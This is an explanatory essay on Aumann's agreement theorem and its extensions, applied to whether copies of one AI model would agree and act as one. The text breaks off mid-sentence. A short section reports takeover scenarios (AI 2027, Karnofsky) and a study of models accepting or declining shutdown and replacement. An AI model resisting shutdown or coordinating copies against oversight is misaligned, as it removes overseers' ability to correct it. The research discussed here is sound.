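# Belief divergence among agents with identical goals and the limits of Aumann agreement

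## Shared goals, separate beliefs, and the claim about AI copies

Agents with identical goals rank every outcome in the same way. They can still act against each other, because each has seen different evidence and so holds different beliefs about which action will bring about the outcome they all want. Economists, game theorists and philosophers have long studied how far rational agents can differ in this way. The best-known result dates from 1976, when the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. The subject now has practical importance because a company can run one trained large language model as thousands of copies at once, each working from different material.

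Suppose a hiker is lost in one of two valleys, north or south, and two rescuers, Anna and Ben, want only to find him alive. Both start out thinking the two valleys equally likely, and they set off separately. Anna finds a glove on the northern trail, and Ben picks up a faint phone signal from the south. There is one helicopter. Anna radios the pilot to fly north, while Ben radios to send it south.

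To the pilot this might look just like a quarrel between people who want different things. Ben might own a lodge in the southern valley and want the publicity. The way to tell the two cases apart is to let Anna and Ben put all their evidence together. If they want the same thing, started from the same view and reason correctly, they will then ask for the same valley. A Ben who is after publicity will go on asking for the south whatever Anna shows him, and it would take a bargain or an order to move him. (The test does depend on the shared starting point. Two people who began with different probabilities could look at the same glove and the same signal and still differ, with no difference in goals at all.)

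### The terms

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it receives its own evidence, and a *posterior* is what it assigns after updating on that evidence. Anna and Ben have a *common prior*: each gives the north a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior. For a piece of evidence e,

P(north | e) = P(e | north) × P(north) / [P(e | north) × P(north) + P(e | south) × P(south)].

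Suppose Anna would find such a glove with probability 0.6 if the hiker went north and 0.2 if he went south, since other people lose gloves too. Her posterior for the north is 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If Ben would pick up his signal with probability 0.1 if the hiker went north and 0.8 if he went south, his posterior for the north is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11, and neither he nor Anna has made a mistake.

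Their *pooled information* is all the evidence that either of them has. If the glove and the signal are independent once the valley is fixed, their odds multiply. The glove gives odds of 3 to 1 for the north and the signal gives 1 to 8, so the combined odds are 3 to 8, or a probability of about 0.27 for the north. Both rescuers would now send the helicopter south. Anna's glove still affects the estimate, since without it the probability would be 0.11.

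Much of the theory describes evidence with an *information partition*, which divides the possible states of affairs into cells. Here, a state specifies which of two valleys the hiker is in, whether there is a glove for Anna to find, and whether there is a signal for Ben to hear, so there are eight states. Anna's partition has two cells, the four states with a glove and the four without, and she learns only which cell contains the true state. Ben's partition divides the same eight states by whether there is a signal.

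Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Anna radios Ben about the glove and the connection drops before he answers, he may know about it, but she doesn't know that he knows, so it isn't common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge if they stand over the glove together, looking at it and at each other. In Aumann's result, "knowingly" refers to common knowledge in this strict sense.

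In AI, a *model* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network turns input into output. An *instance* is one running copy of a model together with the text in its *context*, which consists of its instructions, what it has read, and its own earlier reasoning. Two instances looking for the same software fault, one with the server logs in its context and the other with last week's code changes, are in roughly the same position as Anna and Ben. The comparison is only rough because weights are not a table of probabilities, and it is far from obvious that two instances with the same weights share a prior.

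### Whether copies would act as one

Several writers on the future of AI expect copies of one system to behave almost as a single agent. Wei Dai (2019) made the economic version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Dai observed that human companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and attributed much of that cost to people wanting different things. Owners have to monitor managers, workers have to prove their worth with expensive signals, and trades fall through because one side knows something the other does not. Dai argued that nearly all of these costs would disappear in a company staffed by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can, if every copy served the chief executive's intentions. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of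 one AGI should not run an entire economy.

The claim covers only coordination costs "caused by value differences". Dai includes trades that fail because of unequal information, which is reasonable because a copy that shares your goals has no motive to mislead you about what it knows, though it still has to tell you. In an earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai made the bolder suggestion that even AIs with different goals could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they attach to outcomes.

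Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already addressed the worry that copies diverge. It discusses emulations, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman expected competition to favour groups of copies that would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He granted that different experiences might change the copies' values, but the group could prevent this by deleting each copy after a short spell of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. If a job required more learning than one spell allowed, the group could save the state of a trained copy and make further copies from it. Shulman was writing about values, but a reset would erase differences of belief just as well. In a seminar abstract, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*,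 he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

A reset also discards what the deleted copy learned. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a central AI that would keep this knowledge. It would send out specialised copies and then reabsorb what they had learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Copies would share their internal states without putting them into words, resulting in "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Of the arguments on this side, Patel's deals most directly with belief. He put the chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work at 25%.

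In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are working at about fifty times human speed by September 2027. Staff at the company that built it have started saying "Agent-4 thinks that" to refer to the whole collective. A note defends this usage on the grounds that the collective is far more homogeneous than any human organisation, has nothing like the same internal factions, and consists of copies that don't mind being shut down, because resisting would get in the way of the work. But the scenario doesn't treat copying as enough to produce such a collective. Large organisations made of an earlier system, Agent-2, are "not very effective", and another note acknowledges that in two months the Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade's worth of history, in which ideas spread, mutate and evolve.

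A calculation by Holden Karnofsky shows how much depends on whether AI copies would coordinate. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumed that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes about 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years. Alternatively, they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky explicitly assumed that the copies would coordinate in order to ask what would follow, and he did not argue that they would.

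One argument for unity requires no communication. Kulveit (2025) makes it in *The Pando Problem*, named after an aspen grove in Utah with some 47,000 genetically identical trunks on a single root system, which can fairly be counted as one organism or many. Suppose an AI predicts what another AI with much the same training will do in some situation. It can treat the prediction as evidence about what it will do itself, and act accordingly. If both reason this way, they act together without exchanging messages. The argument requires that the systems share beliefs about the future, and that each can take its own beliefs as good evidence of the other's.

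The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that agents with identical values can still coordinate quite poorly, because many other things affect coordination. Successful organisms and organisations often enforce shared values within one brain or team, but do so much less across a species or nation. Hanson took this as a sign that enforcing shared values on a large scale is difficult. Parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences may take a lot of resources.

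He also thought that Shulman's reset could lose useful skills. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may have no easy way to merge into one mind containing everything they have learned. If the group keeps a single version instead, the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains Shulman hoped for. Hanson conceded that workers copied from one intensively trained original would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he saw no reason to expect the same at a much larger scale.

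The 2026 essay *AI identity is not tied to its model* makes a more recent case for separateness, based on AI agents on Moltbook, a website where they post and reply to one another. An agent called Pith, whose operator had moved it from one company's model to another's, described the change as "waking up in a different body" and went on posting as Pith. Another agent seemed to spend all its time spreading the hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. The essay concludes that an agent's identity depends more on its context than on its weights. It asks whether, if there were millions of copies of you, each with its own life history and memories, you would regard any of them as yourself. On this view, a population of AIs would look more like a civilisation than a single actor, and a sudden takeover would be less likely because it would need the whole population to coordinate.

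Posts on a site like that are thin evidence of what an agent would do when something was at stake, and a commenter on the essay made a similar objection. The commenter argued that an agent whose context is full of hadiths infers that its user wants hadiths and supplies them, but the same model refuses when a long context leads up to something its training opposes. On this view, context ordinarily has next to no influence on a model's values and changes only its "instrumental" judgements about which action will serve them. The author replied that the remaining variation was enough to cause trouble, since one model will take up the cause of any religion or culture depending on its context. They did not settle the question. But even if the commenter is right, instances could still conflict, because an instrumental judgement is a belief, and two instances with the same values and different instrumental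 judgements are in the same position as Anna and Ben.

### What "the same AI" means

Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "same". The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several meanings that people conflate. Two outputs may come from exactly the same weights, or only from weights that share an early stage of training but were later fine-tuned differently (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of material). They may come from a shared context, or from separate contexts with access to the same store of notes. They may also have been subject to the same reward in training, which is the score used to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

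AI systems can share any two of weights, context and reward without sharing the third. Two instances of one model might each solve half of a mathematics problem and receive one score for the combined answer, so they have the same weights and reward but different contexts. Two models from rival companies might take turns in one conversation and share its score, so they have the same context and reward but different weights. Or one model might play red, blue and green in a game, with training rewarding each colour's moves only for that colour's success. The three players then have the same weights and read the same text, but their rewards differ, so training gives red no direct incentive to help green.

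A comment on the post adds a behavioural sense, which is whether an AI treats another as itself. Hao and Ho (2026) tested something close to this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They told five openly available models that another deployment existed with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them. Fewer than 1% of responses were yes. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to, without expressing any wish or preference. The share of yes responses was 70% for versions trained to equate "I" with their weights, 80% for those trained to equate it with their goal, and zero for those trained to equate it with a single running process.

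The training also changed which replacements the models would accept. Before training, they approved being shut down and handing their work to an identical deployment in 47% of responses, and to an unrelated replacement in 58%. After training on the weights definition, the figures were 74% and 18%. These are choices in written scenarios, and a model that says a copy is itself may still not work well with it. But the results do suggest that shared weights don't settle whether a model will treat its copy as itself, and that a modest amount of training can shift this in either direction.

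From here on, we assume for the sake of argument that every instance of a model ranks outcomes in the same way. Shared weights don't guarantee this, as the red and green players show, and it may well be false of real systems. The assumption grants the most important premise of those who expect copies to act as one, and it sets aside Hanson's worry that values will drift. Two instances of one model can then differ only in what their contexts contain, and the dispute is about how far that difference can separate their beliefs and how easily they can close the gap.

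## Aumann's theorem and how exchanging opinions leads to agreement

Suppose Anna and Ben can radio each other one number at a time and nothing else. Anna sends 0.75, her probability for the north. Ben knows that she would have sent 0.33 if there had been no glove on her trail, so he can work out that she found one. He combines the glove with the phone signal he picked up and sends back 0.27. Without a signal he would have sent 0.93, so Anna can work out that he picked one up, and she sends 0.27 too. They have reached the probability that all their evidence supports without telling each other what that evidence was.

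Aumann proved the general result behind exchanges like this one in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He published the four-page paper "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics was trivial once the framework was in place. That framework was new to economics. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed the idea of common knowledge in 1969, but according to Koessler's survey *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (2000), Aumann was the first to formalise it for economists.

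### The theorem and its proof

Take a set of possible states, a common prior P over them, and an information partition for each agent. If A is the event in question, an agent who learns that the true state lies in cell C has the posterior

P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C).

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same prior. By Aumann's theorem, if it is common knowledge between them that her posterior for A is q₁ and his is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

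To prove this, we need to express common knowledge in terms of partitions. Anna's cell at the true state contains the states she can't rule out, so she knows something when it holds throughout that cell. She knows that Ben knows it when it holds throughout every cell of his that overlaps hers. Each further "knows that" adds another layer of overlapping cells, alternating between hers and his. Let S be the set of states we get by starting with Anna's cell and adding these layers until no new states appear. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in S.

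S is a union of Anna's cells and also a union of Ben's. Repeating the construction from every state divides the whole space into sets with this property. The result is the *finest common coarsening* of the two partitions, the most detailed partition whose cells all have it.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's posterior is q₁. Then she has that posterior in every one of the cells C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ into which her partition divides S. For each of them,

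P(A and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ).

The cells don't overlap, so adding up these equations gives

P(A and S) = q₁ × P(S), and therefore q₁ = P(A | S).

Ben's cells also add up to S, so the same sum over his cells gives q₂ = P(A | S). The two posteriors are therefore equal. Intuitively, P(A | S) is a weighted average of Anna's posteriors across S, and also of Ben's. Each person's posterior is the same throughout S, so the average equals that posterior.

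The theorem applies whatever Anna and Ben want, so it covers rivals as well as partners. Identical goals help only by removing the motive to lie about one's posterior. The proof requires a common prior, so that P(A | S) is the same number for both of them. It also requires full common knowledge, because if someone's posterior varied within S, we could no longer conclude from the sum that it equals P(A | S).

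The theorem also seems to require that each agent knows how the other's partition divides the states. Aumann argued that this does not make the theorem less general, because a complete description of a state includes what each person learns in it. His argument is fair, but it makes the state space very large, since the space must cover every way either agent might have received information. Koessler notes that the framework suits a "small world", in which agents can list all possible surprises in advance.

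A similar argument works for decisions. Suppose Anna would send the helicopter north in all her cells in S. Then north is the right choice for someone who knows only that the state is in S, because it is right whichever of her cells contains the true state. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. Likewise, if Ben would send it south in all his cells in S, south is the right choice for that person. If Anna and Ben rank outcomes the same way, north and south can't both be right unless the choices are tied. So agents with identical goals and a common prior can't have common knowledge that they favour different choices. Koessler credits this generalisation to Cave (1983) and points out that agents who share a decision rule can use each other's observable actions as the messages.

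### Aumann's four-state example

Ordinary knowledge of the other person's opinion is not enough to guarantee agreement, as Aumann showed with a small example. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Anna's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and Ben's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The event A is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1.

Anna learns that the state is 1 or 2, and one of those two belongs to A, so her posterior is 1/2. Ben learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so his posterior is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior. Both of the states Anna considers possible lie in Ben's cell {1, 2, 3}, so she knows his posterior is 1/3. Ben can't tell whether Anna's cell is {1, 2} or {3, 4}, but her posterior would be 1/2 in either case.

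Anna and Ben disagree even though each knows the other's posterior. But Ben doesn't know that Anna knows his. He thinks the state might be 3, and in that state Anna would be in {3, 4} and couldn't rule out state 4, where Ben would be certain of A. The set S from the proof starts with Anna's cell {1, 2}, adds 3 through Ben's cell and then 4 through Anna's, so it is the whole space. Anna's posterior is 1/2 throughout S and equals P(A | S), as the proof requires. Ben's is 1/3 at three of the states and 1 at the fourth, so it is not common knowledge and can differ from hers.

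Now let them announce their posteriors in turn, beginning with Anna.

1. Anna says 1/2. She would have said this in any of the four states, so it rules out nothing.
2. Ben says 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so this rules out state 4 for both of them.
3. Anna says 1/2 again. In state 3 she would have started with {3, 4}, lost state 4 after Ben spoke, and now said 0. Her answer rules out state 3.
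4. Ben has only {1, 2} left, and says 1/2.

Anna says 1/2 twice. Ben learns nothing the first time, but the second time he moves from 1/3 to 1/2, because his own announcement has changed what she would have said in state 3. The table gives the dialogue for each possible true state.

| True state | Anna | Ben | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
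| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More than one exchange is often necessary because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people estimate the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss. They first treat every possible bias as equally likely, and then each tosses the coin privately some number of times. Someone who sees h heads in n tosses should say (h + 1) / (n + 2). One head in one toss gives 2/3, and so do three heads in four tosses. If Anna says 2/3 and Ben says 1/3, and neither knows how many tosses the other made, each has some reason to favor their own figure.

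Aumann stopped the calculation there and said only that the exchange would continue until the two figures were equal. We can finish it if we also assume that each person was equally likely to get one toss or four. Suppose Anna saw three heads and a tail, and Ben saw one head and three tails. Anna says 0.67. Ben thinks she probably had only one toss, so he raises his estimate only to 0.45. If he had seen a single tail, he would have said 0.52, so Anna can tell that he had four tosses. Together they have four heads in eight tosses, so she says 0.50. If she had seen only one toss, she would have said 0.43, so Ben now knows that she also had four, and he says 0.50 too.

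### Why the dialogue has to end

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis first read Aumann's paper in 1977. They recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. In 1982 they proved that when the number of states is finite, a dialogue of this kind always ends with the two agents agreeing after finitely many announcements.

As in Anna and Ben's exchange, the listener responds to each announcement by discarding every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Aaronson (2015) explains why this process must end in agreement in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students. As long as the agents' opinions differ, exchanging them must split a cell in at least one agent's partition. Split cells never rejoin, because these agents forget nothing, and a finite set of states allows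 only finitely many splits.

This reasoning also limits how long the dialogue can last. Call a state *open* if it is consistent with everything said so far. Suppose two consecutive announcements, one from each agent, rule out no open state. Then each agent's number would have been the same at every open state. This is the situation in Aumann's proof, with the open states as S, so the two numbers are equal and neither agent can learn anything from further announcements. Until then, every two consecutive announcements rule out at least one open state, so a dialogue that starts with N states settles within 2N announcements. In the four-state example the limit is eight, and Anna and Ben had agreed by the fourth.

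*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives a bound of the same form for any number of agents who share one utility function. If their private signals can take M joint values, each agent changes its action at most M times, and all of them have settled after M times as many steps as there are agents. M can be astronomically large for real questions, which makes such guarantees rather weak. *The Complexity of Agreement* gives bounds that don't depend on the number of states, but they guarantee only approximate agreement.

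Perfectly rational agents can seem stuck or erratic before they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that for any number n, there is a case in which two agents each repeat a different figure n times, then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues*, they showed that any finite list of alternating opinions could have come from two rational agents with some common prior and some pair of partitions, as long as neither agent claims certainty and the other then disagrees. So if two agents trade the same pair of conflicting numbers for an hour, the transcript alone doesn't show that either is irrational or that they began with different priors. You would also have to know what evidence each might have had.

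Aaronson drew a more testable consequence, that you should be unable to predict in which direction a fellow Bayesian will next disagree with you. His reason was that your expectation of their next opinion should equal your own current opinion. This holds for the rescuers on the mountain, where Ben could work out everything Anna knew from her number. When Anna sends 0.75, she expects a reply of 0.27 with probability 0.275 and 0.93 with probability 0.725, which average to 0.75. It fails in Aumann's four-state example, where Ben could work out nothing from Anna's number. There, Anna is at 1/2 and knows for certain that Ben is about to say 1/3. The claim always holds for an eavesdropper who has heard the whole conversation and has no private evidence. After Anna's first announcement, the eavesdropper would put A at 1/2 and expect Ben's answer to average 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1, which is also 1/2.

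With more than two agents, it matters who can hear whom. If every announcement is public, agreement follows much as before. If the agents talk in pairs, Koessler reports, two further conditions apply, which Parikh and Krasucki identified in 1990. First, messages must be able to travel from every agent to every other, perhaps through intermediaries. Second, the sure-thing principle is no longer enough, and messages must also satisfy a convexity condition. Roughly, what an agent would say on learning "E or F" must lie between what it would say on learning E and on learning F. Probabilities satisfy this condition, but a bare "north" or "south" does not, since there is nothing between them. Krasucki later showed that the sure-thing principle is enough if the network has no loops, as when everyone talks only to one central agent. Other work has removed the restriction to finitely many states.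 For example, *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) allows many agents and a state space of any size.

### Agreement without pooled information

Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, then take turns stating the probability that the two coins match. Anna's coin lands heads. Ben's is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 1/2. She would have said 1/2 after tails too, so Ben learns nothing about her coin and also says 1/2. Repeating the exchange never changes their answers. Both probabilities are 1/2 in every state, so they are common knowledge, and Anna and Ben agree in Aumann's full sense. But if either had revealed how their coin landed, the other would have known at once whether the coins match. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use essentially this example and call the result a false consensus.

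The shared figure can be more confident than 1/2. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself profitable, and ask whether the two are in the same financial position. Suppose that they are 90% of the time, and that both are profitable as often as both are losing money. Each firm will then assign a probability of 0.9 to their being in the same position, whether or not it is profitable itself, and hearing the other's figure will not change its own. The firms will be just as confident in the 10% of cases where their positions differ, although pooling what they know would show them that they are wrong.

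The deadlock breaks if Ben also sees Anna's coin whenever his own lands tails. When both coins land heads, Anna says 1/2, and Ben, who hasn't seen her coin, also says 1/2, just as before. But if his coin had landed tails, he would have known whether the coins matched and said 0 or 1. Anna now knows that his coin is heads, so she says 1. Two agents who have just said the same number may therefore still have something to learn from each other if their agreement is not yet common knowledge, as it isn't here after the first two announcements.

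Kong and Schoenebeck also found a broad class of cases in which agreement does pool everyone's information. They measured the value of an agent's evidence by its *mutual information* with the answer, which is the average amount the evidence would reduce uncertainty about the answer, given what the agents have already said. In the coin example, each coin alone is worth 0 bits, but the two together are worth 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer. Agents can reach a false consensus in this example because the coins are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

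This can't happen when the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed, because together they are then worth at most the sum of what each is worth alone. If n agents talk until each one's remaining private evidence is worth at most a small amount ε, all the evidence they have not yet conveyed is worth at most nε. Anna's glove and Ben's signal are independent once the valley is fixed, which is why the rescuers' three messages brought them to the pooled figure of 0.27.

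Many practical questions are more like the coins. For example, one of the two instances looking for a software fault has the server logs, and the other has the code changes. If the fault appears only when a particular request reaches a particular altered line, the request and the alteration may each look harmless alone. Instances that exchanged only probabilities could agree on a figure that they would abandon once they saw each other's evidence. The remedy is to exchange the evidence itself, but this takes time and requires the instances to pick out what is relevant.

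The outcome also depends on the form of the question. Lehrer and Samet consider two firms that each know their own profit, a whole number, and ask whether the second firm's profit is higher. They prove that the firms can never have common knowledge of a shared probability strictly between 0 and 1 for this, whatever common prior they start from. To see why when profits have a finite range, suppose the firms exchanged probabilities and stopped at such a shared value. Take the highest profit the first firm could still have. At that profit, it must still think the second firm might have a larger one. But a second firm with that larger profit would know it was ahead of any profit the first firm could have, and would have stated a probability of 1. With a finite range, the exchange must therefore continue until both firms know whether the second firm's profit is higher, even though they share only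 probabilities.

### Bets and the no-trade theorem

People also reveal what they believe by offering to bet. Agents with identical goals would have no reason to bet against each other, since they don't care which of them ends up with the money. But Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem applies even to traders who care only about themselves.

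Their traders have already made every trade that benefits all sides, and each then receives some private information. None of them likes risk for its own sake. Suppose it becomes common knowledge that some further trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it. Milgrom and Stokey proved that everyone must then be indifferent between making the trade and leaving it, and if they all positively dislike risk, there is no trade at all. The ordinary reasons for trading, such as insurance, are already used up, so anyone who still wants to trade must be hoping to win a bet. The other side's willingness is then evidence that the bet is a bad one. (They report that Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about not wanting to join any club that would have him as a member.)

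They illustrate it with a bet of one dollar, which Anna wins if the answer to some question is yes and Ben wins if it is no. One of five signals occurs, with these probabilities:

| Signal | With answer yes | With answer no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Anna's partition of the signals is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and Ben's is {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. The true signal is 3. Anna knows the signal is 3 or 4, so she gives yes a probability of 0.20 / 0.30, or 2/3. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, so he gives no a probability of 2/3. Each expects to win, so they bet if they rely only on their own evidence. They still bet if they think one step ahead. Anna can see that Ben would want the bet whether the signal was 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

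Working inward from the ends of the table shows what is wrong. At signal 1, Ben knows the signal and refuses, because yes has a probability of 0.8. So if Anna is in {1, 2} and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2, where she has a one in four chance of winning, and she should refuse in that cell. She also refuses at signal 5. Ben, in {4, 5}, can therefore get a bet only at signal 4, where his chance is one in four, so he refuses there too. Both might still accept only at signal 3, where the odds are even. If they are at all averse to risk, they both decline.

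Koessler describes a related result that Sebenius and Geanakoplos published in 1983, in which two players take turns saying whether they still want a bet. In his example, the first four answers are yes, but the player who answers fifth has learned enough from the other's acceptances to refuse. With finitely many states, one player always eventually refuses, for the same reason that the exchange of probabilities always ends.

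The no-trade theorem does not require a full common prior. Milgrom and Stokey's traders need to agree only on how likely each signal is given each answer. They may start with different probabilities for the answer, because in the first round of trading they have already made any bets based on that difference.

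## How many messages agreement takes and how accurate it is

Anna and Ben needed only three messages, but the general limit from the last section is twice the number of possible states, which is enormous for most real questions. Aaronson's 2005 paper *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how much they know. Aaronson had set out to prove his suspicion that honest, rational people go on disagreeing because they would have to talk for too long, but found he was wrong.

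### Aaronson's bound

Let f be the quantity in question, a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the hiker went north. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, Anna and Ben count as agreeing if the probability that their estimates of f differ by more than ε is at most δ. If they take turns stating their current estimates, they agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the maximum is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), or 2,000 messages.

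The proof follows the mean square of an estimate, its squared value averaged over all states using the prior. Anna's estimate is 0.75 if she finds a glove, which has a probability of 0.4, and 0.33 otherwise, so its mean square is 0.29. Once she has announced her estimate, Ben has both her number and his own evidence. Averaged over all the states in which she would announce a given number, his new estimate equals that number. It follows that

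mean square of Ben's new estimate − mean square of Anna's estimate = average of (Ben's new estimate − Anna's estimate)².

For the rescuers the right-hand side is 0.09, so the mean square rises to 0.39. In general, if the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared difference is more than δε². Each message sent while they disagree this much therefore raises the mean square by more than δε². Estimates never exceed 1, so their mean square can't either, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson mentioned that the mean square can rise by no more than 1/4 in total, which lowers the limit from 2,000 messages to 500.

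Instead of exact numbers, the agents can send only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with the estimate of an imagined listener who hears every message but has no private evidence. The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²). But the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he made no effort to reduce, is 3,072, so the guaranteed maximum for our example becomes about six million messages.

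The probability δ is calculated from the shared prior, so the guarantee means little if the truth is something both agents consider extremely unlikely. The agents are also guaranteed to agree only at some point in the conversation, and they may disagree sharply again after the next message.

Aaronson also constructed a case in which the number of messages grows almost as fast as 1/ε². Anna holds a row of signs x₁, x₂, …, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Ben holds a similar row y₁, y₂, …. The quantity they want is

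1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Anna's first estimate reveals x₁. Ben can now work out x₁y₁, which moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, so she can work out y₁x₂, and a new gap opens. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, Aaronson's construction gives each of them about 960 signs, and they exchange some 1,900 messages.

They could agree much sooner by saying less. In Aaronson's alternative, each sends about eleven signs in a single message, adding more random noise to each successive sign. The noise makes the remaining gap small enough to meet the same standard of agreement. But their shared estimate ignores the other 950 or so signs, which neither has said anything about.

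For N agents, the bound depends on who can talk to whom. If a message can get from any agent to any other in at most d steps, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree. With 1,000 agents who all talk to one central agent, d is 2, and the bound for our ε and δ is eight million messages, up to a constant factor. If the same agents pass messages one way around a ring, it is about two trillion. In both cases, each pair has up to a 5% chance of failing to agree. To get a 95% chance that all pairs agree at once, we would have to divide δ by N², which would make both totals a million times larger.

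### The cost of working out what to say

The number of messages does not measure the work of interpreting them. When Ben replies, Anna has to consider every state in which he would have given that reply, which depends on what he would have inferred from her first message in each state. Every further message adds another layer of inference. If Ben's evidence consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10,000 possibilities for his evidence alone.

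Aaronson's solution was to have the agents sample. He assumed that each agent can calculate f for any given state and can draw random states consistent with either agent's initial evidence. Anna draws some states that fit what she has seen. She then draws states that Ben would consider possible in each of those, then states that she would consider possible in each of Ben's, and so on, with one layer per message. Both agents also add a little noise to the numbers they announce, which hides small sampling errors. Even an observer with unlimited computing power, given the transcript and everything the agents knew, could barely distinguish them from perfect Bayesians.

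The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 1/2, estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 count as agreement, and the agents may fail to reach even this half the time. The procedure still needs more than 2^36,864 samples, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expected later work to reduce this greatly, partly because real agents can probably sample states that fit the conversation so far, which he had not assumed. He concluded that computation is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, which may be right even though nobody could run this procedure.

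Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth pointed out in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) that Aaronson had reduced taking part in the conversation to computing correct posteriors, which is itself hard. They required only *calibration*, which means that when an agent says 0.7, the event happens about 70% of the time. This must also hold when we look only at the occasions on which the other agent had just said a particular number. An agent can check its calibration without a prior, but it needs a record of similar past cases with known outcomes.

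They also proved a new result for Bayesian agents who hold beliefs about many outcomes at once and tell each other only which action they would take. The agents reach approximate agreement in order 1/(εδ) rounds, however many outcomes there are. For our ε and δ this is 200, up to a constant factor.

### Agreement without a common prior

Aaronson came to think that the common prior was the assumption most at odds with real disagreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), revised as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), examines what agreement requires without it. The analysis covers N agents, human or artificial, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. Nayebi treats these functions as objectives that people want AI systems to share. The mathematics is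 the same if the functions give probabilities, so we can also read a task as a question on which the agents must agree.

The distance between two priors, written ν, is the sum over all states of the difference between the probabilities they assign. If Anna starts at 0.5 for each valley and Ben starts at 0.8 for the north and 0.2 for the south, ν is 0.6. For each task, Nayebi's agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's protocol. The total number of messages is at most of order

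MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The term containing D comes from reaching a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, on the order of N messages are enough to split a cell in some agent's partition. With N agents and D states, there can be at most about ND splits before every agent knows the true state. Each task therefore takes at most on the order of N²D messages.

The rest is Aaronson's bound for agents in a ring, with the permitted failures divided among all pairs and tasks. This part is looser than necessary because Nayebi quotes Aaronson's bound with δ² where the original has δ. With the original bound, the same steps give M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

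Nayebi also proved lower bounds. For some choices of tasks and priors, any protocol whatever must use at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits. A stronger bound applies to protocols that first construct a common prior as Nayebi's does, provided each bit can change the relative odds of two states by no more than a constant factor. In the worst case these need order

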